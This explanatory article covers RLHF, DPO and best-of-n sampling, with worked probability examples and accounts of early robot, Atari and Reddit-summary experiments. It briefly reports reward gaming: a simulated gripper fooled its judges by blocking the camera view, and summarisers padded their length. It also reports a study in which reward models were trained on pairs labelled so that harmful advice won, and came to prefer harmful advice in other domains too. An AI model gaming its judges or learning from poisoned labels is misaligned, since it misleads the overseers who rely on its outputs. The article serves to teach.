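# How training on human preference comparisons shapes AI behaviour on tasks that are hard to specify

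## What is a hard-to-specify task, and why train on comparisons?

Preference training adjusts an AI model using judgements about which of two outputs is better. A person reads two summaries of the same article, or watches two clips of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and train the model to produce the kind of output people chose. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a second model, the reward model, on the comparisons to give the higher score to the output a person would prefer. They then train the main model, called the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

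*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces the idea behind RLHF to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers people's goals from their choices. By then, RLHF had become the main method for fine-tuning large language models, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat.

A hard-to-specify task is one for which nobody can state in advance a rule that picks out the correct outputs. Methods that train on human comparisons exist because many goals are hard to write down as rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A formula for success would have to take the robot's sensor readings as input, and nobody knows how to write it. A rough formula often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but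 isn't what people wanted.

### Work a program can check, and work it cannot

If someone asks a language model for 17 times 24, a program can check the answer by computing 408 and comparing the two. Such a program, called a verifier, is a function V(x, y) that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Unit tests do the same for code. According to *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), one such check costs a fraction of a cent and takes a few milliseconds, which is why developers can afford to grade millions of attempts.

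No function reliably measures how good a summary is. An article can have many good summaries, and the automatic metric researchers usually use, ROUGE, only measures how much wording a summary shares with one that a person wrote. A summary that drops the word "not" can share nearly all the wording and reverse the meaning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses summarisation as its test case partly because ROUGE had tracked human judgement poorly in the past.

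They did narrow the task. Their models summarized posts from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a good summary was one that faithfully conveyed the post to somebody who would read nothing else. That definition removes much of the vagueness, but a reader still has to judge which of two summaries meets it better. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the point formally by separating uncertainty about the right output that more context would settle from uncertainty that remains whatever the context, and it links the second kind to subjective disagreement. Telling the model whom a summary is for reduces the first kind, but it doesn't resolve a disagreement between two readers who want different things.

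### Three reasons why a task resists specification

AI researchers often call checkable tasks "crisp" and the rest "fuzzy", following a 2024 post by Leike in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The word "fuzzy" covers different problems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) applies it both to spotting a bus in a photograph and to working out what a research paper implies. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on testing AI systems, notes that a task may be fuzzy because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether a clear goal has been met. For preference training, it helps to distinguish three cases, because a comparison is evidence of something different in each.

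Some tasks are *recognisable*, meaning that people know success when they see it but cannot define it. Anyone can tell whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but it is hard to say which joint positions and velocities should earn a reward, and how much. Christiano and colleagues could not see how to write that reward by hand, so they trained the backflip from comparisons. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe the user's grasp of such a goal as implicit. They are encouraged by image recognition, where models learned from labelled pictures to tell cats from dogs, although nobody had spelled out the visual difference. Judges of recognisable tasks mostly agree and are mostly right, so their comparisons are a sound measure of success. The difficulty is conveying their standard to the model.

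Other tasks are *contested*. Two people can read the same pair of short stories with care and prefer different ones without either being mistaken. Hiring more judges would show how many people prefer each story, but it wouldn't establish a correct answer. According to Casper and colleagues, the usual methods treat differences between judges as noise, so the majority wins when preferences conflict. A model trained on the pooled votes learns the taste of whichever judges the developer happened to recruit. Leike and colleagues recognised the problem of whose preferences to use and how to trade them off, but deliberately left it outside the scope of their proposal.

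A third group of tasks is *hard to judge*. For example, a judge who has not read a long book can respond only to how convincing an argument about what it shows sounds, even though the argument may be factually right or wrong. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard to supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Random mistakes cancel out over many judges, but training on more comparisons only reinforces an error that the judges share. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and others in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

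The same task can fall into any of these categories, depending on who judges it and what they know. A good summary of a short post is largely recognisable. Summarisation becomes contested when readers weigh brevity against coverage differently, and hard to judge when the source is a novel the judge has not read.

Agreement rates don't measure how much of the disagreement between judges comes from taste and how much from haste or difficulty, and even a high rate doesn't prove the judges right. In the Reddit project, two researchers picked the same summary 73% of the time (give or take 4 points), and hired labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time (give or take 2). Choosing at random would give 50%. Casper and colleagues report a range of 63% to 77% across three well-known projects.

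### What a comparison asks of a person

A developer who cannot write a formula could ask people to demonstrate the task, to score attempts at it, or to compare attempts.

Training on demonstrations requires someone who can do the task. No person can show a machine how to move a body with a very different number of limbs from their own, and far more people can recognise a good poem than can write one. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats this gap between judging and producing as one of the main reasons preference data works so well. Demonstrations also tend to limit the model to the demonstrator's skill, whereas a judge can reward an attempt better than any they could make themselves.

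Leike and colleagues made this intuition explicit by assuming that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because a judge who does not know the answer cannot mark it either. They proposed having the model explain its answer, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to devise. That seems right for a proof, but much less certain for the argument about the unread book, where the judge will fail to catch a fluent explanation of a wrong answer.

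Scoring an output takes less skill than demonstrating the task, but the scorer has to keep a steady scale, so that a 7 for a summary today means the same as a 7 yesterday. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their contractors took three to five seconds on average to choose between two clips, each one or two seconds long. The benefit to the learning algorithm varied by task. The team also tried fitting the reward model to exact numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robotics, but neither form of feedback was consistently better on Atari video games.

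Comparisons are easy to collect partly because they leave out a lot, most obviously the strength of the preference. Casper and colleagues give an example in which judges always value an action of type A at 1. An action of type B is worth 10, but the judges notice its value only 40% of the time and otherwise put it at 0. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, even though the judges' own flawed valuations of B average 0.4 × 10 = 4, four times as much as A. Some projects do ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes early work at the AI company Anthropic that used an eight-point scale, with a strong preference for one answer at each end. The team then reduced each rating to which answer was preferred before training the reward model.

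A comparison also does not show absolute quality, since the winner may be the less wrong of two wrong answers. Nor does it show whether the judge chose a summary for its accuracy, tone or length, and only the pattern across many pairs can separate these. Written criticism would give far more information per judgement, but it is difficult to turn into a reward. Correcting answers takes more work and a more skilled judge than comparing them.

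### Where comparisons enter the training of a language model

Developers apply preference training after two earlier stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model is fluent and has broad knowledge, but it is not yet trained to answer requests. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model imitates example answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as bringing out and formatting abilities the model already has more than adding new ones. Preference training comes next. Developers of many recent systems then add *reinforcement learning with a verifier*, in which the model attempts a problem and earns a reward only if a check confirms the answer. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced this last stage under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

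The amount of training data differs enormously between stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and the intermediate versions from every stage of a family of models built at the Allen Institute for AI. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies the smaller models in the family, which have 7 billion adjustable parameters, and lists the data used in the later stages of the reasoning version.

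| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount, Olmo 3 Think (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text, predicting the next token | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | About 2.3 million examples |
| Preference training (DPO) | Pairs of outputs, one marked as better | About 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | Its own attempts, scored by a check | About 105,000 prompts |

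For the larger, 32-billion-parameter version, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days and everything afterwards about 9.

Not every developer keeps to this order. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the standard recipe changed. In 2022–23 it was SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning against that model. Open recipes of 2024 used DPO and a verifier in the later stages. Large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became central in 2025, and in 2026 recipes split up into many specialist models. Where every task has a check, developers may drop comparisons altogether. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this reason for using a verifier and no reward model, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that teams training models for checkable reasoning and agent work often skip the preference stage.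 Comparisons are still used for subjective tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, calls RLHF still necessary for such tasks and regards verifiers as its complement.

The "preference" in a comparison can come from an AI model instead of a person. A GPT model judged some of the pairs for the chat version of Olmo 3, and Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown.

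### Generalisation and attribution

People collect comparisons to improve a model's outputs beyond the ones compared, so the value of comparisons depends on *generalisation*. This can mean three things, in order of increasing ambition. The model may do better on new prompts for the same task, such as summarising a Reddit post it has never seen. It may do better on new tasks, so that comparisons of summaries improve its letters or stories. Or it may do better on tasks that are too hard for the judges to assess.

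Some experiments fall between these levels. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, took models trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and had them summarise news articles, which is the same task on a different kind of text. For new prompts and new tasks, researchers can test generalisation by asking people to judge the outputs. This doesn't work for tasks where people can't judge the outputs reliably. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that anyone relying on generalisation from easy tasks to these hard ones has to predict it, because they can't measure it directly.

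*Attribution* means working out how much of the behaviour is due to the comparisons, which depends on what the model would do if developers had left the comparisons out, or changed them, and kept the rest of the training the same. Scores before and after a stage are not enough to establish this. The largest Tülu 3 model scored 30.4 after SFT on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat, 49.8 after DPO and 51.4 after the verifier stage. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.4, 59.9 and 67.3. These scores suggest that the preference stage produced most of the improvement in chat and slightly harmed mathematics. But no model in the sequence skipped DPO and went straight to the verifier stage, or got more demonstrations in place of DPO, so the scores cannot show what the comparisons contributed that other training would not have.

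The contributions of pretraining and comparison training also don't have to add up to 100%. *What Broke & Why* observes that reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts the model already makes. A model that saw no sonnets in pretraining would write none for a judge to prefer. If a model did see sonnets in pretraining but wrote poor ones until it was trained on comparisons, removing either stage would eliminate its good sonnets.

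Answering the counterfactual question properly requires training a second model along a different branch. Ettinger and colleagues did this with Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which goes directly from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO, and their release lets others build further branches. Human comparisons are harder to vary. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. An outsider who wants to change the judges and retrain has to gather new comparisons or make do with public collections such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer sets.

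## How does a set of comparisons change what a model does?

A toy example shows how RLHF and DPO use people's choices to change a model's probabilities. Suppose a model can write only three summaries of a Reddit post. It writes summary A, which is vague, 60% of the time. It writes summary B, which gives the main point, 30% of the time, and summary C, which also gives the outcome, 10% of the time. Judges usually prefer B to A and C to B.

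### From choices to rewards

The standard link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each output y for a prompt x a number r(x, y), the reward, and assumes that a judge's choice depends only on the difference between two rewards. Leaving out the prompt for brevity:

P(B preferred to A) = sigmoid(r(B) − r(A)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

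When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

If judges prefer B to A 73% of the time and C to B 73% of the time, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 fit their choices. These rewards imply that judges will prefer C to A 88% of the time, but the real rate may differ. No set of rewards can fit judges who prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert points out that human preferences can be circular in this way when the choices are complex, and that they also drift over time and depend on how the question is framed.

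Comparisons don't record how strongly a judge prefers an output, so the difference in reward between two outputs reflects how consistently judges choose one over the other, not how much better they think it is.

The reward model that learns these numbers is usually a language model with a new final layer. The original layer scores every possible next token, and the replacement produces a single number. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, write this as r = w · h. Here h is the list of numbers the network has computed by the last token of the answer, and w is a list of learned weights. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

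loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model's reward for B is 1 higher than its reward for A, the loss is 0.31 when the judge chose B and 1.31 when the judge chose A. In the second case, training pushes the two rewards closer together.

Developers adapt this recipe to how people judge. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that popularised RLHF for general instructions. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed the pairs from each prompt as one unit. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even on an obvious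 pair.

### From rewards to behaviour

A developer could now train the policy to earn the highest possible reward, but the best policy would then write summary C every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because expected reward gives no credit for variety. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

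maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(y) is the probability of output y under the policy in training, and π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs produced by the policy in training. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that used to be rare. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

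With β = 1, leaving the summariser unchanged gives an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty, for a total of 0.5. Always writing C gives a reward of 2, but the penalty is log(1/0.1) = 2.3, so the total is −0.3. The best policy is somewhere between these two.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, set out a short derivation of the exact answer. Define a candidate policy π₁ by multiplying each starting probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the total Z, so that the results add up to 1:

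π₁(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π₁(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substitute this for the reward in the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π₁)

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π₁. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times exp(r/β).

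For the summaries with β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Halving β squares them.

| Summary | Reward | Starting probability | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β = 1, B remains more likely than C even though judges prefer C, because B started out three times as likely. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

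An output with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Language models rarely assign exactly zero to anything, but the same arithmetic makes very rare outputs hard to promote. For an answer with a starting probability of one in a billion to become as likely as the model's usual answer, its reward must be about 21β higher.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution by trial and error. The policy generates an answer, and the reward model scores it. The algorithm then subtracts the penalty from the score and makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, and applied the KL penalty at each token.

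### Learning from the pairs directly

DPO uses the same solution in the other direction. If the best policy follows from the reward, the reward can be read off from the policy, as r(y) = β log(π₁(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z is the same for both, so it drops out. Rafailov and colleagues put what remains into the reward-model loss:

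loss = −log sigmoid(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

Every term is now a probability that a language model can compute, so the developer can train the policy on the comparisons as an ordinary classification problem. Using the table's values with β = 1, log(0.34/0.10) for C minus log(0.38/0.30) for B is 1, up to rounding, which matches the reward gap between them.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the model more strongly favours the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

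"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" compares DPO with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with ones written by people, and preferred DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures fell to 36% and 26%. Dropping the explicit reward model did not make the policy transfer worse in this test, but the models had at most 6 billion parameters and the paper describes the evidence as initial.

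### Picking the best of several attempts

A reward model can also improve outputs without further training the policy. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. With n = 4, the summariser returns A only if all four attempts are A, which happens 0.6⁴ = 13% of the time. It returns C if at least one attempt is C, which happens 34% of the time, and B in the remaining 53%.

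So best-of-n also reweights the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the weight depends on an answer's reward quantile, meaning the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. Best-of-n therefore depends only on the order of the rewards, and raising C's reward from 2 to 20 would change nothing. Under the KL objective, the same change would make the model give C almost every time. The paper uses the quantile result and the exp(r/β) formula to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic.

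Best-of-n also limits how far behaviour can move. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence from the starting model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that researchers had often treated as exact. For n = 4 the limit is 0.64, and the summariser's actual divergence is 0.52. Because the limit grows with the logarithm of n, large shifts require a great many answers per prompt. Rafailov and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at around 128 answers per prompt in their dialogue test, and a system has to generate all of those answers each time somebody asks a question. Best-of-n also does little to bring out behaviour the model almost never shows. If one answer in a thousand is excellent, sixteen attempts will include an excellent one less than 2% of the time.

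### Fixed pairs and fresh outputs

Ordinary DPO is *offline* because it trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, often written by other models. RLHF is *online* in the sense that the policy keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score, even if people have stopped making comparisons. The two methods have the same ideal solution, but they can produce different models when the pairs cover only some of the possible outputs.

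Suppose the summary comparisons include only A and B. With β = 1, the DPO loss can fix the ratio of their probabilities, but it contains no term for C. A policy that writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10 has the same loss as one with 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90. In RLHF, raising C's probability to 0.90 would incur a KL penalty of about 1.8, because the algorithm measures the penalty on the policy's current outputs. The change would improve the RLHF objective only if the reward model scored C highly enough to outweigh the penalty.

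Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *The Importance of Online Data*. Offline methods are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data cover everything that any policy might write, while online RLHF needs the data to cover only what policies close to the starting model might write. To address this, they kept DPO's fixed pairs and added a KL penalty measured on fresh outputs, which needs no new judgements. On the Reddit summaries, this method had a higher win rate than plain DPO and stayed closer to the starting model.

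The example also explains why DPO can make chosen answers less likely, which puzzled its early users. In the policy that writes C 90% of the time, both the chosen summary B and the rejected A have become less likely. Song and colleagues argue that this is desirable if both answers in the pairs are mediocre and the network has learned features that point to a better one. Without such features, the probability taken from A and B can just as easily go to something worse. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) gives a reason to expect mediocre chosen answers. It reports that about 80% of those in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that developers might well train on them.

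A developer can collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues did so from the start, and found that it kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. In online DPO, the current policy writes pairs of answers, a judge (often another AI model) picks the better of each pair, DPO updates the policy, and the cycle repeats. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that this helps because each update makes good answers more common. The next batch then contains more comparisons between good answers, which show how to improve further. In their simplified setting, cutting the remaining error to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data if all the pairs come from the starting model, but only a fixed number of extra rounds if each round uses new pairs from the current model.

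That proof assumes a judge whose choices follow the true preferences. If an AI judge has a consistent bias, each new round of comparisons will repeat it.

### What the comparisons leave open

No number of comparisons fully determines the reward. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it changes neither the predicted choices nor the loss. This particular ambiguity does not harm training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by such a shift lead to the same best policy, since the shift cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to 1. Developers choose a convenient zero point. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. But raw scores cannot be compared across prompts, so an answer that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily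 better than one that scores 3 on another.

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), such an ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Real preference data often fail this test because they cover a tiny fraction of possible outputs. Suppose that in every pair the judges saw, the winning summary was both more accurate and longer. A reward for accuracy and a reward for length then fit the choices equally well. But they score a long, inaccurate summary differently, and by the time the policy writes one, training may already be pushing it in that direction. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* recommends pairs with as few irrelevant differences as possible, so that it is clear which difference led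 to the choice.

How a reward model fills these gaps depends on the features it has learned, many of which come from pretraining. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed this by pretraining language models five times each, changing only the random seed, and then training five reward models from each run on the same preference data. On held-out Reddit comparisons, the 25 reward models of any given size had nearly identical accuracy, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time, so accuracy on familiar pairs could not show which of them would reward the right things elsewhere.

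Weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten final layers on the same data, each on top of the same frozen language model, and the average variance in their scores for the same answer was above 4. Some of that variance may be harmless, since each model can set its own zero point for each prompt. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour answers written by the language model they were built from, regardless of which preference data they were trained on.

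### Why training on some prompts affects others

The exact solution applies to one prompt at a time. It changes the relative frequency of answers the starting model can already give, and leaves the probabilities unchanged for prompts not used in training. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "policy reshaping" and distinguishes it from making new behaviour reachable. It classes most offline preference training as reshaping, whereas imitating outside examples can either reshape existing behaviour or make new behaviour reachable.

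Comparisons of Reddit summaries can also affect how a model writes a letter, because a language model uses the same parameters to compute probabilities for every prompt. An update that makes one summary more likely therefore also shifts the probabilities of other texts, most of all those the network represents in similar ways.

In the simplified policies that Kim and colleagues analyse, the new probability of an answer is proportional to the old one times exp(θ · φ(x, y)), where φ lists the answer's features and θ is a single set of weights for all prompts. Suppose judges prefer summaries that open with the main point, and training raises the weight on that feature from 0 to 1. The odds of such an opening then rise by a factor of 2.72 on every prompt where the feature applies. A letter that opens with its main request, previously 20% likely, becomes 40% likely. Training has therefore changed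 how the model writes letters, although nobody compared any, but only by reweighting answers it could already give.

The feature that spreads may not be one the developer wanted. Puri and Prakash built pairs of sound and harmful advice, labelled the harmful answer as better, and trained an existing reward model on 1,000 such pairs about medicine. Before training, the model never scored the harmful answer higher on their test pairs. Afterwards, it did so on 86% of pairs in seven other areas, including law, careers and home repairs. When they trained the original model on financial pairs instead, the figure was 97%. As a control, they used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one won. That model preferred harmful advice in about 10% of all test pairs. Narrow training alone therefore made the model somewhat worse at judging advice, but the reversal came from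 labelling harmful answers as better.

The policy changed less. When the team used the same pairs to apply DPO to the Llama model underlying that reward model, it gave the harmful answer the higher probability per token in 67% of test pairs for the medical data and 71% for the financial data, up from 25%. For a Qwen model, the share rose only from 22.5% to about 30%. None of the DPO-trained models' 800 answers to open-ended questions was misaligned. A model can come to favour one answer in a pair over the other while both remain too unlikely for it to write.

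## What did the first experiments show?

Between 2017 and 2022, three projects applied preference training first to simulated robots and video games, then to summaries, and then to requests of almost any kind. The robot and game tasks had a true score, which the researchers could hide from the learner and use afterwards to check its results. Summaries and open requests had no such score, so the researchers used people's judgements to measure the results as well as to train the models.

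### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind began with tasks that already had a reward function. They hid the reward from the agent (the program learning the task), trained it on people's choices between short clips, and used the hidden reward to measure how well the agent did. The tests covered eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, and seven Atari games.

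Three small neural networks served as the reward model. They scored each moment of a clip, and the clip's reward was the sum of those scores. A single choice between clips therefore helped to set a reward for every moment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm could maximise that reward. The system showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, although the team later found that choosing pairs this way made results worse on some tasks.

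These agents' behaviour is easier to attribute to the human comparisons than a language model's is, because the agents had no pretraining and started from random behaviour. The team also removed other clues to the goal. They blacked out the score on the game screen, and they let a robot's attempt continue after it fell over, since ending it early would have hinted that falling was bad.

With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all the robotics tasks. To see how much human error mattered, the team also trained agents on the choices of a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. People's choices were usually slightly less effective than the program's, and at worst half as efficient. With 1,400 of the program's choices, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, probably because the learned reward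 was also high for behaviour that usually comes before success, which makes a task easier to learn.

The Atari results were more mixed. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, which took about five hours. On most games the agent learned substantially from these, often about as much as it learned from 40% fewer choices made by the program. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game's own score. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices beat the one trained on the score. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) call that result superhuman, but they also report that the method failed completely on a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout. The Qbert agent never cleared the first level, perhaps because clips of a second or two from that game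 are confusing to judge.

Each result with human judges comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the robotics tasks, and contractors with written instructions on what counted as better supplied the rest. The instructions for the hopping robot were to judge by movement to the right and use height only to break ties. These experiments therefore tested whether comparisons can convey a goal that somebody has already put into words. On a four-legged robot called Ant, people's comparisons worked better than the program's, apparently because the instructions told people to favour a robot that was standing upright.

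Two failures had different causes. When all the comparisons came at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and it kept the ball in play indefinitely. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward network then has to estimate the value of situations nobody has judged, and its estimates can be too high. Fresh comparisons can correct such errors. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the other failure, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which fooled the judges into thinking it was grasping the object. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have rewarded the same behaviour. The team added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

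### The backflip

The method was meant for behaviour with no ready-made reward function, such as the backflip. Teaching the one-legged robot to backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. It learned to flip, land upright and flip again. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars, although changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers made all these comparisons themselves. The evidence for these behaviours is video, as there was no score for them.

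The backflip was awkward to specify by hand, but not impossible. According to a footnote in OpenAI's post, the team wrote a reward function for it in two hours. The function rewarded backward rotation, with a bonus for height and smaller terms for joint movement and backward sliding. It produced a backflip, but the team, who had also made the comparisons, thought it much less elegant than the one learned from them. Using comparisons also saved about an hour of human work.

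In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) tested learning from comparisons against learning from a video demonstration and human ratings. They gave a robot one video of a backflip. People rated, from 1 to 5, how closely short clips of the robot's behaviour resembled the matching part of the video, and the robot learned to earn high ratings. The team trained a second robot on comparisons, using the same number of human judgements, and a third on a hand-written backflip reward.

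| Training signal | Human judgements | Highest backflip reward | Backflips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | None | 19,860 | 2 |
| One video and similarity ratings | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |
| Comparisons | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |

This is a small test, and 350 comparisons is well under half the number used for the original backflip. The demonstration was also unusually convenient, because it was a recording of the robot trained on the hand-written reward. When Gandhi and colleagues used a YouTube video of a person instead, their robot still learned to flip, but they report no score. The reward column is a poor guide to the quality of the flips, since the rewards of two robots that both flipped twice differ by a factor of almost six. Still, the result suggests that when somebody can show the desired behaviour, comparisons may not be the most efficient way to teach it.

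### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues moved to summarization, a task with no true reward to hide from the model. They used supervised fine-tuning to train their models to imitate the "TL;DR" summaries that Reddit users write of their own posts.

The team took more care with its labellers than an earlier OpenAI project had. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the earlier labellers often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average, and the trained models were correspondingly mediocre. This time OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than per summary, held video calls with them and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers.

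Labellers compared the models' summaries of new posts with the ones the posters had written. A score of 50% would mean that labellers preferred each equally often. Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons 61% of the time. A model about ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries scored 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons scored 70%.

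Part of that margin came from length. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models came to write summaries of the maximum length allowed. When the team adjusted for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70% to 65%, so length accounts for about a quarter of its lead over the human summaries.

The human summaries were also an undemanding standard. Reddit users had written them quickly for their own posts, and the supervised models had learned to write like those users. When labellers rated the trained model's summaries on a seven-point scale, they gave a perfect overall score only 45% of the time. OpenAI notes that, because of the cost, the team never tried spending a similar budget on high-quality demonstrations and training a model to imitate them. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons beat imitation of ordinary Reddit writing, but it leaves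 open how they would fare against imitation of good writers.

To test transfer to news, Stiennon and colleagues had the models summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and very different in style. They describe the summaries as nearly as good as the human-written ones that come with the articles, and after an adjustment for length, labellers rated the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries higher. The models trained on comparisons also did better on news than models that had only imitated Reddit summaries, which suggests that the preference stage taught something about summarising that was not tied to Reddit. But the models had read plenty of news in pretraining, so only their later training lacked news articles.

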